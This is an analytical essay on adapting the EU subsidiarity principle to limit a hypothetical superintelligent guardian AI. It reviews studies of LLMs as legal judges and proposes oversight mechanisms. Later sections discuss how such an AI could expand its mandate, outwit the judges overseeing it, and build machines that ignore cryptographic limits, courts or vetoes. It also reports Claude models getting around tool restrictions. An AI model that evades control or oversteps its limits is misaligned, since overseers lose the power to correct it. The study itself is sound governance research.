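The preferences are easier to measure, but the communities have reasons to misreport them. Suppose the city claims to want a limit of 12. The average rises to 6, and the apparent loss from a uniform limit rises to 16 + 4 + 36 = 56. That is more than the loss from spillovers, so if no agreement is available, the city's exaggeration stops the centre from acting, and the city's waste keeps flowing down to the village.

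Other considerations don't fit into the sum. Ederveen and colleagues point out that governments can learn from one another's experiments when their policies differ, and that delegates in a central legislature may trade favours at everyone's expense. They also warn that centralisation is often irreversible in practice, so it is worth hesitating before starting. They conclude that each case needs its own careful study.

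### A procedure for a guardian AI

The procedure below draws on all of these. The middle column lists questions that evidence can answer, at least in principle, while the right-hand column lists questions that require value judgements and can't be settled by evidence.

| Step | What the guardian can measure or look up | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the objective and who set it | Whether the framework contains the objective, and who approved its wording | Whether the objective is worth having |
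| 2. Establish the harm | How likely and how large it is, and who would suffer it | What counts as harm |
| 3. Estimate what the communities can do, alone and together | Their staff, money and past results, and the chance that an agreement would hold | How good is good enough |
| 4. Find out why they haven't done it | Whether they lack the means, have made a start, or reject the goal | Whether a refusal can justify intervention |
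| 5. Compare the options, including doing nothing | The likely results of each | How to weigh different harms, and how much self-government is worth |
| 6. Choose the least intrusive help that would work | Which kinds of help would work | Which kind intrudes least |
| 7. Set an end date | How soon the communities could take over | How much risk to accept in handing the job back |

No step is purely a measurement. But the guardian can do most of the work in the middle column, and the communities can do much of the work in the right-hand column when they agree the framework. The European Commission advises its officials to state their assumptions, weights and value judgements openly. A guardian should go further and treat them as fixed inputs that it cannot change.

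The wording of an objective can decide the result, so the guardian should have to trace any intermediate aim at step 1 back to an outcome that people put in the framework. If it can't, the procedure ends at that step.

At step 3, the guardian must stop if the communities can do well enough themselves. Suppose the framework forbids the escape of engineered pathogens, and one community's laboratory inspections have lapsed. The guardian estimates a 2 per cent chance of an escape each year. If neighbouring communities lent some inspectors, the chance would fall to 0.4 per cent, and if the guardian took over, it would fall to 0.1 per cent. If the framework accepts a risk of up to 0.5 per cent, the guardian must stay out, even though an escape would be a quarter as likely if it took over. If the limit is 0.3 per cent, the guardian may go on to step 4.

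The result therefore depends on the acceptable level of risk, a number that no inspection of the laboratories could reveal and that Article 5(3), the grid and the guidance all omit. A framework can't set this number for every danger in advance. When it hasn't set one, the guardian should ask the people who can amend the framework instead of choosing a number that suits the case.

### Four meanings of "cannot"

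Suppose inspections have lapsed in four communities, each for a different reason. The first is unable to inspect because it has no trained inspectors and no money to hire any. The second is unwilling. Its government accepts the goal in public, but ministers have told inspectors who are ready to work to leave a profitable company alone. The third is merely slow. It passed an inspection law last spring and will have its first inspectors in eighteen months. The fourth disagrees with the goal because it has studied the evidence and decided that the research is worth the risk.

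The grid's phrase "ability or possibility" fits the first of these communities well and the others badly. The grid also includes a question about how the authorities' preferred actions differ, but attaches no consequence to the answer. Even the ICC's rule, which separates "unable" from "unwilling", has no category for a government that openly rejects the aim.

Each community needs a different response. Money and training would probably solve the problem in the community without inspectors, but would be useless where ministers are protecting a company. In that case, the guardian might publish what it knows and set a deadline, then inspect only that company's laboratories if the deadline passes. The slow community may need no help if the problem can safely wait eighteen months, and temporary cover if it can't.

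The hardest case is disagreement, where better inspectors won't help because the community doesn't want what they would achieve. If an escape from a laboratory would mostly kill people elsewhere, the guardian may still have good reason to act, since the neighbours never accepted the risk. But it should record that it is overruling the community for the neighbours' sake, not that the community "cannot" run its laboratories. The community's dissent should then go to whoever can change the framework. If the danger stays inside the community, the case for acting is much weaker and depends on whether the framework protects people from their own community.

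The guardian could often tell the four cases apart by offering help and watching the response. A community that can't inspect its laboratories will usually accept free inspectors, and a slow one can produce dates and a budget. An unwilling government tends to find reasons to delay. One that disagrees will usually refuse and explain why. But a community might refuse only because it distrusts the guardian, so it would be better for a neighbour to make the offer.

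### Help, end dates and emergencies

When the guardian compares its options at step 5, it should include ways of making cooperation work. A guardian could be good at fixing the problems that make an agreement unreliable, such as secret cheating and poor information. Suppose the treatment-plant agreement had a 50 per cent chance of collapse. Its expected cost would be 30, and the uniform limit would be better. If the guardian merely measured the river and published the results, that chance might fall to 10 per cent. The agreement's expected cost would then be 14, and each community could keep its own limit.

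At step 6, the guardian should therefore start with information, then try money or training, then monitor an agreement, and consider taking over only when these would fail. People may disagree about the order, and some communities would rather accept a binding rule than constant monitoring, so where possible the guardian should ask the community concerned which it prefers.

The end date at step 7 should be automatic, so that the guardian's authority lapses unless it passes the whole test again. In 2018 the Task Force looked for powers that the EU could permanently hand back to the states and found none, because it saw added value in every existing field. That may have been correct, but a review that starts from the existing arrangement makes it easy to keep everything. The European Commission now promises expiry dates for some EU rules.

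An end date can fail if the community loses its ability to do the job in the meantime. After five years of guardian inspections, the local inspectors will have found other work, and a fresh test would show that the community can't cope. While the guardian is in charge, it should therefore have to help rebuild the inspection service, and the new test should consider what the community could do after a reasonable time to prepare.

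Some emergencies leave no time to complete all seven steps before acting. If a pathogen is already leaking, the guardian should seal the building first and complete the test afterwards. But the EU's urgent proposals show the risk of allowing this exception, since the Commission both decided that they were urgent and skipped the assessments. The framework should define an emergency in advance, perhaps as a harm that would spread beyond control within a week. The emergency power should also expire after a few days unless the guardian has completed the full test by then.

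## Can AI systems apply such a test reliably?

AI systems already apply clear legal rules more consistently than human judges do. They are harder to trust with open-ended words like "sufficiently", because a model can give the same answer every time while making a value judgment that nobody asked it to make. The main studies used insurance disputes, exam scripts and criminal appeals rather than subsidiarity cases, so applying their results to a guardian AI involves some guesswork.

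### Asking the same question twice

Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He thought that models trained on so much everyday text might reflect how ordinary people use words.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 short insurance disputes. They put each dispute to each model in nine wordings, for example by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", or by asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. The model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute. Under the plainest wording, three models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes.

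The result is less damning than it looks, because most of the models were small and one of the wordings ("do you disagree" that somebody is "not covered") confuses people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, reached the same conclusion under at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 disputes. Its answers to the plainest question matched the majority view of human readers 83 per cent of the time, while always answering "covered" would have matched it 61 per cent of the time. But GPT-4 dates from 2023. Purushothama and colleagues report that the law professor Jonathan Choi had found similar sensitivity to wording, using 2,000 paraphrases of each of five disputes.

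*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes changed their answers when asked the same question again. The researchers turned real cases into 500 hard questions about which side should win, and used the setting that should make the models' answers as predictable as possible.

Newer models are clearly better at reading contracts. *Contract MadLibs*, a post by the law professor David Hoffman, describes an experiment in which researchers hid a term in a contract and asked people and models to pick the original from four options. Lay readers were right about half the time, practising lawyers did somewhat better, and frontier models were right nearly nine times in ten. The researchers didn't reword the contracts, so rewording may still matter, but the experiment makes the older results a poor guide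 to what current models understand.

### Models as formalists

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal's four versions varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had. Changing its instructions did not make it behave more like the judges.

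In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used a problem about which US state's law should govern a car accident. Some versions supplied a fixed rule and others a flexible standard. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, while human judges made errors. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on an April 2026 lecture by Posner, he said law students are rigid in the same way and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

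The perfect score is less meaningful under the standard than under the rule. An "error" in this study was a departure from the surface reading of the law, but some judges who departed from the flexible standard may have been using the discretion it gave them.

Formalism would sometimes be welcome in a guardian AI. If the framework requires the guardian to stay out while the risk of an escape is below 0.5 per cent, it should stay out even when the community's government is obnoxious. But other steps of the procedure require weighing, for example, a community's loss of self-government against a danger to its neighbours.

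Models have been bad at applying such tests. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference.

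Whoever writes a guardian's instructions would therefore strongly influence its decisions, perhaps without realising it. A guardian told to "enforce the framework" might give no weight to self-government, while one told to "treat communities fairly" might ignore the framework. The models in this experiment are now old, and later ones may balance the two concerns better. However, the results for GPT-5 suggest that models were becoming more formalist.

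Katz and Zamir also found much less random variation among the models' decisions than among people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* reports the same for criminal sentences, comparing GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases. This is an advantage, because two communities with the same problem should get the same treatment. But a single guardian with a slight bias towards stepping in would have that bias in every case, whereas some of the different mistakes made by many judges cancel out.

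### What parliaments use AI for

Early in 2026, COSAC (2026) asked the EU's parliaments about AI for its 45th bi-annual report. Of the 36 respondents, including the European Parliament, 27 use AI tools. Fifteen of these rely on tools from outside suppliers, ten built their own, and two do both.

The respondents use AI mostly for clerical work. Eighteen use it to draft or summarise documents, 16 for research and 14 for translation. Only five use it to analyse legislative proposals: both Belgian chambers, the French and Italian senates, and the Maltese parliament. The French Senate and Malta also track EU legislation with it. The analysis can be fairly modest, since the Italian Senate's examples include classifying bills, recognising references to other laws and processing amendments. Sweden's parliament, which sends more reasoned opinions than most, uses AI for drafting, research and translation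 but did not list analysing proposals.

No parliament in COSAC's survey reported using AI to check subsidiarity. Asked what they consult for these checks, 31 named their government and 30 the opinions of other parliaments. The Austrian parliament, whose full reply COSAC printed in an annex, is typical. It has an in-house tool for drafting and summarising, but for subsidiarity it consults the Commission's explanatory memorandum, the impact assessment and its own government. An official may put the impact assessment through a summarising tool first, which the survey would not show.

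Parliaments are cautious mainly because they doubt AI's answers. Of the 33 that replied to a question about risks, 26 named accuracy or reliability, more than named data protection or cost. The Czech lower house cited "serious concerns about the reliability of the responses obtained". The Italian Senate wants a human to be clearly responsible and worries that people could use AI to obstruct parliamentary procedure.

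These worries are reasonable for a tool that makes decisions, but less so for one that helps a committee choose what to read. A small parliament can't study every proposal properly. If a tool flagged 30 of the year's documents and missed two important ones, the committee might still be better off than it is now, provided its members knew the tool missed things.

### Rewording, ignorance and prediction

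A guardian AI should reach the same verdict on the same facts, however they are worded. Otherwise a lawyer could keep rewording them until the verdict changed. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping" and warn that the inconsistency they found encourages it.

The procedure's seven steps make reliability harder to achieve. If a guardian got each step right 90 per cent of the time, however people worded the case file, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole procedure right only about 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Even at 98 per cent a step, about one case in eight would contain an error. Real errors would probably cluster in the hardest cases, leaving more of the others free of mistakes, but a procedure with many steps still requires much greater consistency at each step than a single question does.

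The guardian also has to recognise when it has too little evidence. Models sometimes make up information instead. The University of Chicago Law School reports that courts increasingly receive filings with legal citations that AI made up, and the Spanish parliament told COSAC that people have to check AI summaries for such errors.

The insurance study couldn't show whether models hold back when they should, because human participants could answer "can't decide" while the models had to choose between covered and not covered. A proper test would let a model decline to answer, but it would also have to count needless refusals, since a model that declined every question would never give a wrong answer.

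For subsidiarity, the framework must also cover cases where the guardian doesn't know the answer. The European Parliament's proposed presumption in favour of the lower level would sensibly keep the guardian out in those cases. A guess would then be worse than an ordinary mistake, because it could give the guardian a power it would not have had if it had declined to answer. This could happen if nobody has records of how well a community's inspectors work and the guardian makes up a plausible figure.

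Predicting what a community would achieve if left alone is probably the hardest of these tasks, and none of the studies above measures it. Filling in a missing contract term is a kind of prediction, but the right answer already exists. A guardian would have to predict whether a government will hire its inspectors next year and whether they will be competent.

Such predictions are hard to check even afterwards. People can see how a community manages alone only if the guardian stays out, so a guardian that steps in because it underestimates a community won't find out that it was wrong. Predictions about rare disasters are even harder to check. In the earlier laboratory example, borrowed inspectors would have cut the yearly chance of an escape to 0.4 per cent, just under the limit of 0.5 per cent. To tell those two rates apart with reasonable confidence from escapes alone, the guardian would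 need roughly 18,000 laboratory-years of records, or 180 years from a hundred similar laboratories. It would have to rely instead on near misses and on models of how accidents happen, which leave more room for judgment.

### Which failures will better models fix?

Better models will probably remove many of these failures. Changing a verdict because "no" came before "yes" is clearly a mistake, and so is inventing a figure. Developers can measure such mistakes and train against them.

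Disagreements about values are different because they have no correct answer for the model to find. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes this point about Newsom's question to ChatGPT. Critics mostly doubt that a model can reliably give the correct meaning of a contested word, but the question also presupposes that the word has one correct meaning.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 Thai bar exam answers. The examiners and models largely agreed where the marking rules were explicit. Where the rules left a question of interpretation open, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings. Twenty-two of the models matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none consistently adopted the minority's.

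This would be a serious problem for a guardian AI, because the communities that most need protection often have an unusual view of what counts as good enough. For example, a community might have studied the evidence on dangerous research and accepted the risk. A guardian that had absorbed the majority's view would rule against such a community every time, and because its rulings were consistent, they would look like facts about the community instead of a choice between values.

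Using several models as a panel might not help, because they can agree with one another and still differ from human graders. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. All three ranked the different set-ups in the same order, but their scores correlated only weakly with the consensus of the human graders (between 0.16 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement). On a simpler task, labelling whether something occurred in the text, they matched the humans 96 to 98 per cent of the time.

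Models can also differ in their values. Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that a firm or court that picks an AI legal tool is in effect choosing among competing philosophies of contract. Some legal thinkers regard a contract as a promise, while others see it as an option to perform or pay damages. Rizner suggests that parties who expect an AI to help decide their disputes could name a "model of record" in advance. Naming a guardian's model in advance is sensible but not sufficient, because communities would be agreeing to values they had never seen written down. They would do better to agree on the values first and then check whether the model applies them.

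Asking the guardian for its reasons offers only limited protection. Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) adds that models can write persuasive legal prose without doing the reasoning that normally makes a judgment legitimate. Human judges also rationalise, as Posner stresses, but a model could do so in thousands of cases a day, which no judge could.

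### A trial on past EU proposals

Researchers could learn a lot fairly cheaply by giving models the files on old EU proposals and asking whether each one passed the subsidiarity test. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a correct answer.

The Court of Justice has never annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity, so its judgments contain no examples of a breach. A model that answered "complies" every time would therefore agree with the Court perfectly, and three of the models in the insurance study did give one answer to all 138 disputes. Reasoned opinions are more numerous, but many of them object to the policy or to the EU's power to act rather than to a breach of subsidiarity, and a parliament's silence may only mean that it was short of staff. The Commission's withdrawal of Monti II isn't a clear example of a breach either, because the Commission denied that there was one.

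German judgments on the childcare allowance, tuition fees and health insurance at least include both laws that were upheld and laws that were struck down. But there are few of them, they apply a different test, and they are probably in the models' training data.

A better trial would use labels created for it. Researchers could take perhaps a hundred proposals, half of which had drawn reasoned opinions, and remove the names, dates and outcomes. Lawyers and policy experts from several member states would then assess each file independently and record their answer at every step. If they split, say, six to three, the researchers should keep the split as the label, because a model that gives a near-certain answer on such a file has missed something important.

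The researchers would then alter the files in ways that should have a known effect:

- They could restate the objective, changing "safe ladders" to "the same ladder rules everywhere", and leave the evidence alone. A good system would notice that the new objective merely restates the measure. One that changed its verdict from "fails" to "passes" would have fallen for the trick that Davies described.
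- They could delete the figures on how well national authorities perform. The system should then decline to decide, or apply whatever presumption its instructions contain.
- They could vary the quality of the arguments. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, designed an experiment of this kind, with 15 appeal cases on which real judges had disagreed. Stronger and weaker models argue each side, and the researchers measure how far the verdict depends on the advocate. A guardian has to be open to a community's arguments, but a community shouldn't lose because it could only afford a worse lawyer.
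- They could state how good is good enough, for example that national rules are sufficient if they prevent 90 per cent of serious accidents.

The last change would help separate errors from disagreements over values. Suppose five models split three to two on a file, but all agree once they are given the 90 per cent threshold. Their disagreement was probably about the threshold, which people should set. If they still split, at least one is probably misreading the evidence, and a better model might fix that. The same comparison would work for the human experts, who might disagree about the facts more than they think.

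Researchers can't use old files to test prediction, because a model's training data may include text that reports the outcomes. They would instead need proposals that the Commission has just withdrawn or decided not to make. The models and the experts would each forecast what the member states will achieve within five years without an EU law, and the researchers would seal the forecasts until then. This test would cover only fields where the EU stayed out, which may be the ones where the states were already coping best.

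## Would the rule limit a guardian that outperforms every community?

Subsidiarity would hardly limit such a guardian if the test compared its performance with the communities' own. A guardian AI that ran inspections, hospitals and courts better than anyone else could take over all of them without breaking the rule. The rule can restrain the guardian only if it sets limits that apply even when the guardian would do better, and if someone other than the guardian decides whether it has obeyed them.

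### Why the EU's two tests would not be enough

Cleverness alone shouldn't pass the added-value test, which counts only advantages of scale or effects. But Rost points out that an agent that can find connections between fields has a standing incentive to expand in the name of coordination, and a very capable agent would find connections nearly everywhere. For example, a town's school holidays affect when its laboratory staff are away, which affects the chance that a pathogen escapes, so the guardian could claim authority over the school calendar without lying.

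The insufficiency test should help more, because a community can do a job sufficiently even if the guardian would do it better. Rost expects little from this test, arguing that a far more capable agent can show lower levels to be incapable on an ever wider range of problems. But a village crew that reliably puts out kitchen fires doesn't become incapable when a faster brigade becomes available. It becomes incapable only if people start treating the faster time as the standard, which they may well do.

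### What happens to Oates's theorem

A guardian weakens the economic argument for local control more, because Oates's theorem assumes that the centre gives everybody the same policy. In the river example, the best uniform pollution limit left the village, the town and the city with a combined loss of 26. A guardian could give each the limit it wanted, which would eliminate that loss.

The communities' best alternative was a shared treatment plant, which cost them 10, including negotiations. Suppose the guardian could build and run the plant for 4, since it has nobody to negotiate with. It would now outperform the agreement, and its plant wouldn't close if the city stopped paying.

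The argument for local control earlier relied largely on the losses from uniformity, but now it depends entirely on the value of self-government, which nobody can measure. If the three communities together value making the decision themselves at more than 6, the agreement is still better. If they value it at less, the guardian should take over.

A guardian might not be able to tailor policy this well. It could probably tell that the city was exaggerating its demands, though it might have to watch the city closely. The harder problem is that some preferences don't exist until people have argued about them. The village may settle on its strict limit only after a winter of meetings between its fishermen and the neighbours who would like factory jobs. A guardian that skipped the meetings would have to predict how they would have ended, and nobody could check the prediction.

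### How the mandate grows

Rost describes three ways in which a guardian's mandate could expand, even if the guardian sincerely tries to carry out the original one.

Communities may give the guardian more to do. A parliament that has watched it inspect laboratories flawlessly for ten years will wonder why its own food inspectors still miss things, and may hand over food safety as well. Each such law is democratic, but after thirty of them the parliament has little left to decide. Rost's remedy is a rigid constitution that makes the mandate hard to widen even when a majority wants to. This would also block good changes, as Forethought worries a code that is too hard to amend would do. Rigidity also doesn't guarantee that a rule will last, since German politicians secured the two-thirds majorities they needed in both federal chambers to narrow the country's necessity test.

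The guardian can also exceed its mandate in a crisis without anybody's permission. Suppose it may act only on engineered pathogens, and a natural one starts killing people. It closes the airports anyway and the outbreak stops. Few parliaments will want to condemn the AI that has just saved their voters, so they approve the action afterwards, which gives the guardian a precedent for exceeding its mandate.

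Rost proposes writing the rules for crises in advance, and the obvious historical model is the Roman dictatorship. A dictator held full authority for at most six months and could use it only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the military emergency within sixteen days and resigned. But Rost attributes the dictatorship's success to conditions that a guardian would not meet. A dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other Romans, lived among them, and could expect to suffer for refusing to leave office.

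Third, the mandate could spread into other fields, as far as the school calendar. Complex problems don't divide neatly into fields, so a guardian with power over pathogens can argue in good faith that it needs some power over electricity, shipping or schools. Rost's remedy is an independent body that rules on where the boundary lies. A framework would need all three remedies, because the mandate could grow in all three ways at once.

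### Can institutional design solve the problem?

Rost sorts the failures of a superintelligent authority into those that better technology might fix, those that better institutions might fix, and those for which political theory has no answer yet. Rost puts the expanding mandate in the second group, called "design-tractable", because independent reviewers could enforce boundaries if they were ones a court could apply. Rost admits that this is hard, but thinks governance theory already offers ways to approach this kind of problem.

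This is in tension with the rest of Rost's argument, which is that oversight works only when overseers can judge the work for themselves. Legislators can hold a central bank to account because they and their economists can tell whether inflation is on target. If the bank's reasoning is obscure, they can still question its governor or appoint a new one. Rost argues that such checks would fail together under a guardian that far outthinks everybody, because they all require overseers who can evaluate what it does.

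Rost applies this to legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination, and argues that subsidiarity fails through a different mechanism. But judges who police the guardian's boundaries are overseers too. To decide whether a community could have managed its own laboratories, they must estimate what would have happened without the guardian. The guardian would be better at making that estimate, and probably also at persuading the judges to accept it. Rost nearly concedes this, noting that limits on scope must hold against an agent that can demonstrate the benefits of exceeding them. The question is then again whether such an agent would accept correction at all, and research has not settled it.

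The classification is correct for some boundaries. Judges of ordinary ability can establish whether the guardian's authority expired last Tuesday, whether two named officials approved a raid, or whether food safety is on its list of powers. It is harder for them to establish whether a country's inspectors would cope next year without the guardian. Institutional design can therefore probably enforce dates, lists and signatures against a much more capable guardian, but not the subsidiarity test, which depends on that kind of forecast.

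### Good enough instead of better

One reply to the objection is to drop the comparison and set a fixed standard, like the 0.5 per cent in the laboratory example. A community that holds the yearly risk to 0.4 per cent then keeps the job, however much better the guardian would do it.

The weakness of this reply is that standards tighten over time. Nobody could sell a new car today that met only the safety rules of 1960. Once the guardian has run a few communities' laboratories at 0.1 per cent, their neighbours' 0.4 per cent will start to look negligent, and after the next accident somebody will propose a limit of 0.2 per cent. Each revision may be sensible, but if the standard keeps following the guardian's performance, the communities will end up back under the comparative test a few years later. The framework could require a large majority to tighten a standard and forbid the guardian to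 propose the change, but voters would still notice what the guardian can do.

A fixed standard for each community also works badly for the worst dangers. Suppose fifty communities all comply, each with a 0.4 per cent risk of an escape per year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one escape is about 18 per cent a year (1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 0.18). If a single escape could kill millions of people worldwide, that is far too high, and the limit for each community has to fall, perhaps so far that only the guardian can meet it. This weakens the rule less than it may seem to, because such dangers are the reason for having a guardian. But it means that "good enough" mostly protects communities where a failure would be local or repairable.

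### Self-government at a price

Communities could also answer that they would rather do the job themselves, even if they do it worse. Rost regards this as the principled resistance to an expanding mandate, and thinks that no demonstration of superior ability can override it. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing better than other people gives someone the right to rule them. The community's claim is stronger still on the function reading of the Catholic principle, because the work belongs to the community to begin with.

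This is the best answer in principle, but it doesn't determine how much worse than the guardian a community may do. A town may reasonably accept a slower fire crew. It is harder to justify keeping a hospital where twice as many children die as would under the guardian, particularly since the children had no vote. The answer also doesn't cover harm to people outside the community.

Another difficulty is that a community might not want to govern itself. If its voters willingly hand over control of food, hospitals and courts, they are using self-government to end it. A decent compromise would be to let them delegate these powers, but never permanently, so that later voters could choose again without first having to win a campaign to get them back.

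Rost borrows an account of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which people are unfree if somebody has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, however kindly that person behaves. On this account, a community that keeps its schools only because the guardian chooses to leave them alone is unfree, even if the guardian never interferes. Subsidiarity can't solve this problem, because it governs only when the guardian may use its power. Rost lists this among the problems that need new theory, which seems right.

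### Building communities up first

The Catholic duty to help offers an answer to this objection. If the guardian is better than everybody else, it should also be a better teacher, and could use its ability to make communities capable instead of replacing them. A guardian with this duty would have to show that it had tried to build up a community's inspectors, or that trying would be useless, before it could claim that the community "cannot" do the job. This would be harder for a more capable guardian to show.

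The duty adds risk while the community is learning. Suppose a community with no inspectors has a 2 per cent chance of an escape each year, and training brings this down to 1.2 per cent in the second year and 0.6 per cent in the third. The chance of an escape over the three years is nearly 4 per cent. If the guardian did the inspecting, at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would be about 0.3 per cent. For a danger that could spread, the guardian should do the inspecting while it trains people.

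Dependence begins with that cover, because trainees who know that the guardian will check every laboratory after them have less reason to look hard, and a government that gets excellent inspections for free has little reason to pay for its own. Rost expects the higher level's routine work to displace the lower level gradually, as its better results become obvious. Even successful training can leave a community dependent in a less visible way, because inspectors who learned everything from the guardian will tend to share its blind spots and so judge its work poorly.

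The guardian's help should therefore leave communities able to do the work themselves. Manuals and trained inspectors do this, but an adviser who answers every question immediately may not. Neighbouring communities could test whether local inspectors have this ability by planting a few harmless faults in the laboratories and counting how many the inspectors find without the guardian's help. The drill would carry some risk, and a few communities would fail it, but it would produce evidence about them that didn't come from the guardian.

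### Who decides, if not the guardian?

All of these replies require somebody to judge whether a standard is met, how much self-government is worth, or whether training has worked. If the guardian makes these judgments, it decides how far its own power extends. The communities could instead rely on a boundary court, a veto or an expiry date, which address different weaknesses in the EU's system. Each would also have a drawback in an emergency. Suppose a pathogen starts leaking from a laboratory on a Monday morning.

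A boundary court would address the kind of leniency seen in the Court of Justice. The communities would choose the judges and give them their own experts. The guardian would have to prove its case, as the German federation largely must. A single community with a good case could win alone, whereas national parliaments need allies to trigger a yellow card.

Courts are slow, however, and the French asylum case was apparently still undecided after two years. On the Monday of the leak, thousands of people could die if a court had to approve everything beforehand. A court that rules afterwards causes no delay that day, but it faces Rost's crisis problem, because judges will find it hard to condemn an intervention that has just worked. It would also need to be able to evaluate the guardian's forecasts, so this design suffers most as the gap in ability widens.

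A binding veto would address the weakness of the yellow card, which only requires the Commission to reconsider its proposal. If a set share of communities objected, the guardian would have to stop. The communities wouldn't need to refute the guardian's reasoning or even understand it, so a veto would be more reliable than a court against a much cleverer opponent. The guardian could still try to talk them out of using it.

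The main difficulty is choosing what share of the votes should be enough for a veto. On the EU's figures, a threshold of more than half would have blocked nothing. A threshold of a third would have blocked the proposals on strikes and posted workers' pay, and a threshold of a quarter would also have blocked the one for a European prosecutor's office. More parliaments would probably object if objecting had some effect. The votes on posted workers largely followed economic interest. If a quarter of the communities made money from dangerous laboratories, a threshold of a quarter would let them block every inspection.

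On the Monday, an eight-week waiting period like the EU's would be far too long. The guardian would have to act first, and the communities could then stop it from continuing. This causes little delay, but a veto on Thursday can't undo what the guardian did on Monday, and a hasty veto might reopen the building too soon.

**Powers that lapse** would address the EU's difficulty in handing powers back. The guardian would lose its authority on a set date unless the communities renewed it. This demands the least of the communities, because they only need to know the date to tell whether the authority has expired. But an expiry date has little force if renewal becomes a habit, and a guardian with excellent results would give voters good reason to keep renewing.

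The independent researcher Lucas Assis has proposed a version for emergencies. Two oversight bodies would each have to approve the emergency by a two-thirds vote. A randomly chosen "warden", who could be a person or an AI, would then receive a cryptographic key that works for 72 hours. The warden could not extend the period or change the constitution, and no order would outlast the key. An inquiry into whether the warden acted proportionately would open within a day of the key expiring. To discourage casual use of the procedure, everyone who voted for the emergency would immediately give up their institutional roles until the outcome was known.

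It would probably discourage some justified use as well. On the Monday of the leak, officials might spend hours deciding whether to risk their jobs. The key would have expired by Thursday, perhaps with the outbreak only half contained. Assis also leaves open how serious a crisis must be to trigger the procedure, and admits that the design's success depends on those thresholds.

Assis wants cryptography to constrain the warden whether or not it is virtuous. That is too optimistic for a guardian AI, because an expired key stops only machines that check for a key, and a guardian that can build its own machines can build ones that don't. A guardian strong enough to stop any rogue community could likewise ignore the court and the veto.

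*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) suggests a partial solution. It argues that for many catastrophic dangers, what an AI controls and knows matters more than how intelligent it is. It recommends that models advise by default, that critical actions require hardware-backed approval, and that no single party hold every necessary power. Under this arrangement, a guardian would find the leak and explain what to do, but several communities would control the means of sealing the building and could withhold them without being as intelligent as the guardian. The paper notes an important caveat for purely digital fields, where an AI doesn't have to wait for slow physical processes.

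This separation would have to hold even if the guardian were looking for a way around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. In two of them, the models got around a restriction, such as a fee for data or a limit on a web tool, instead of stopping. The real-world impact was minimal.

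People can also give an adviser the power to decide by always taking its advice. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, but could not let it determine a sentence. Rost thinks this distinction lasts only while judges can still form their own view. If communities held the keys to the laboratory but turned them whenever the guardian recommended it, they would be in much the same position as communities with no keys. If they insisted on checking the guardian's advice first, they would sometimes not finish by Monday evening.
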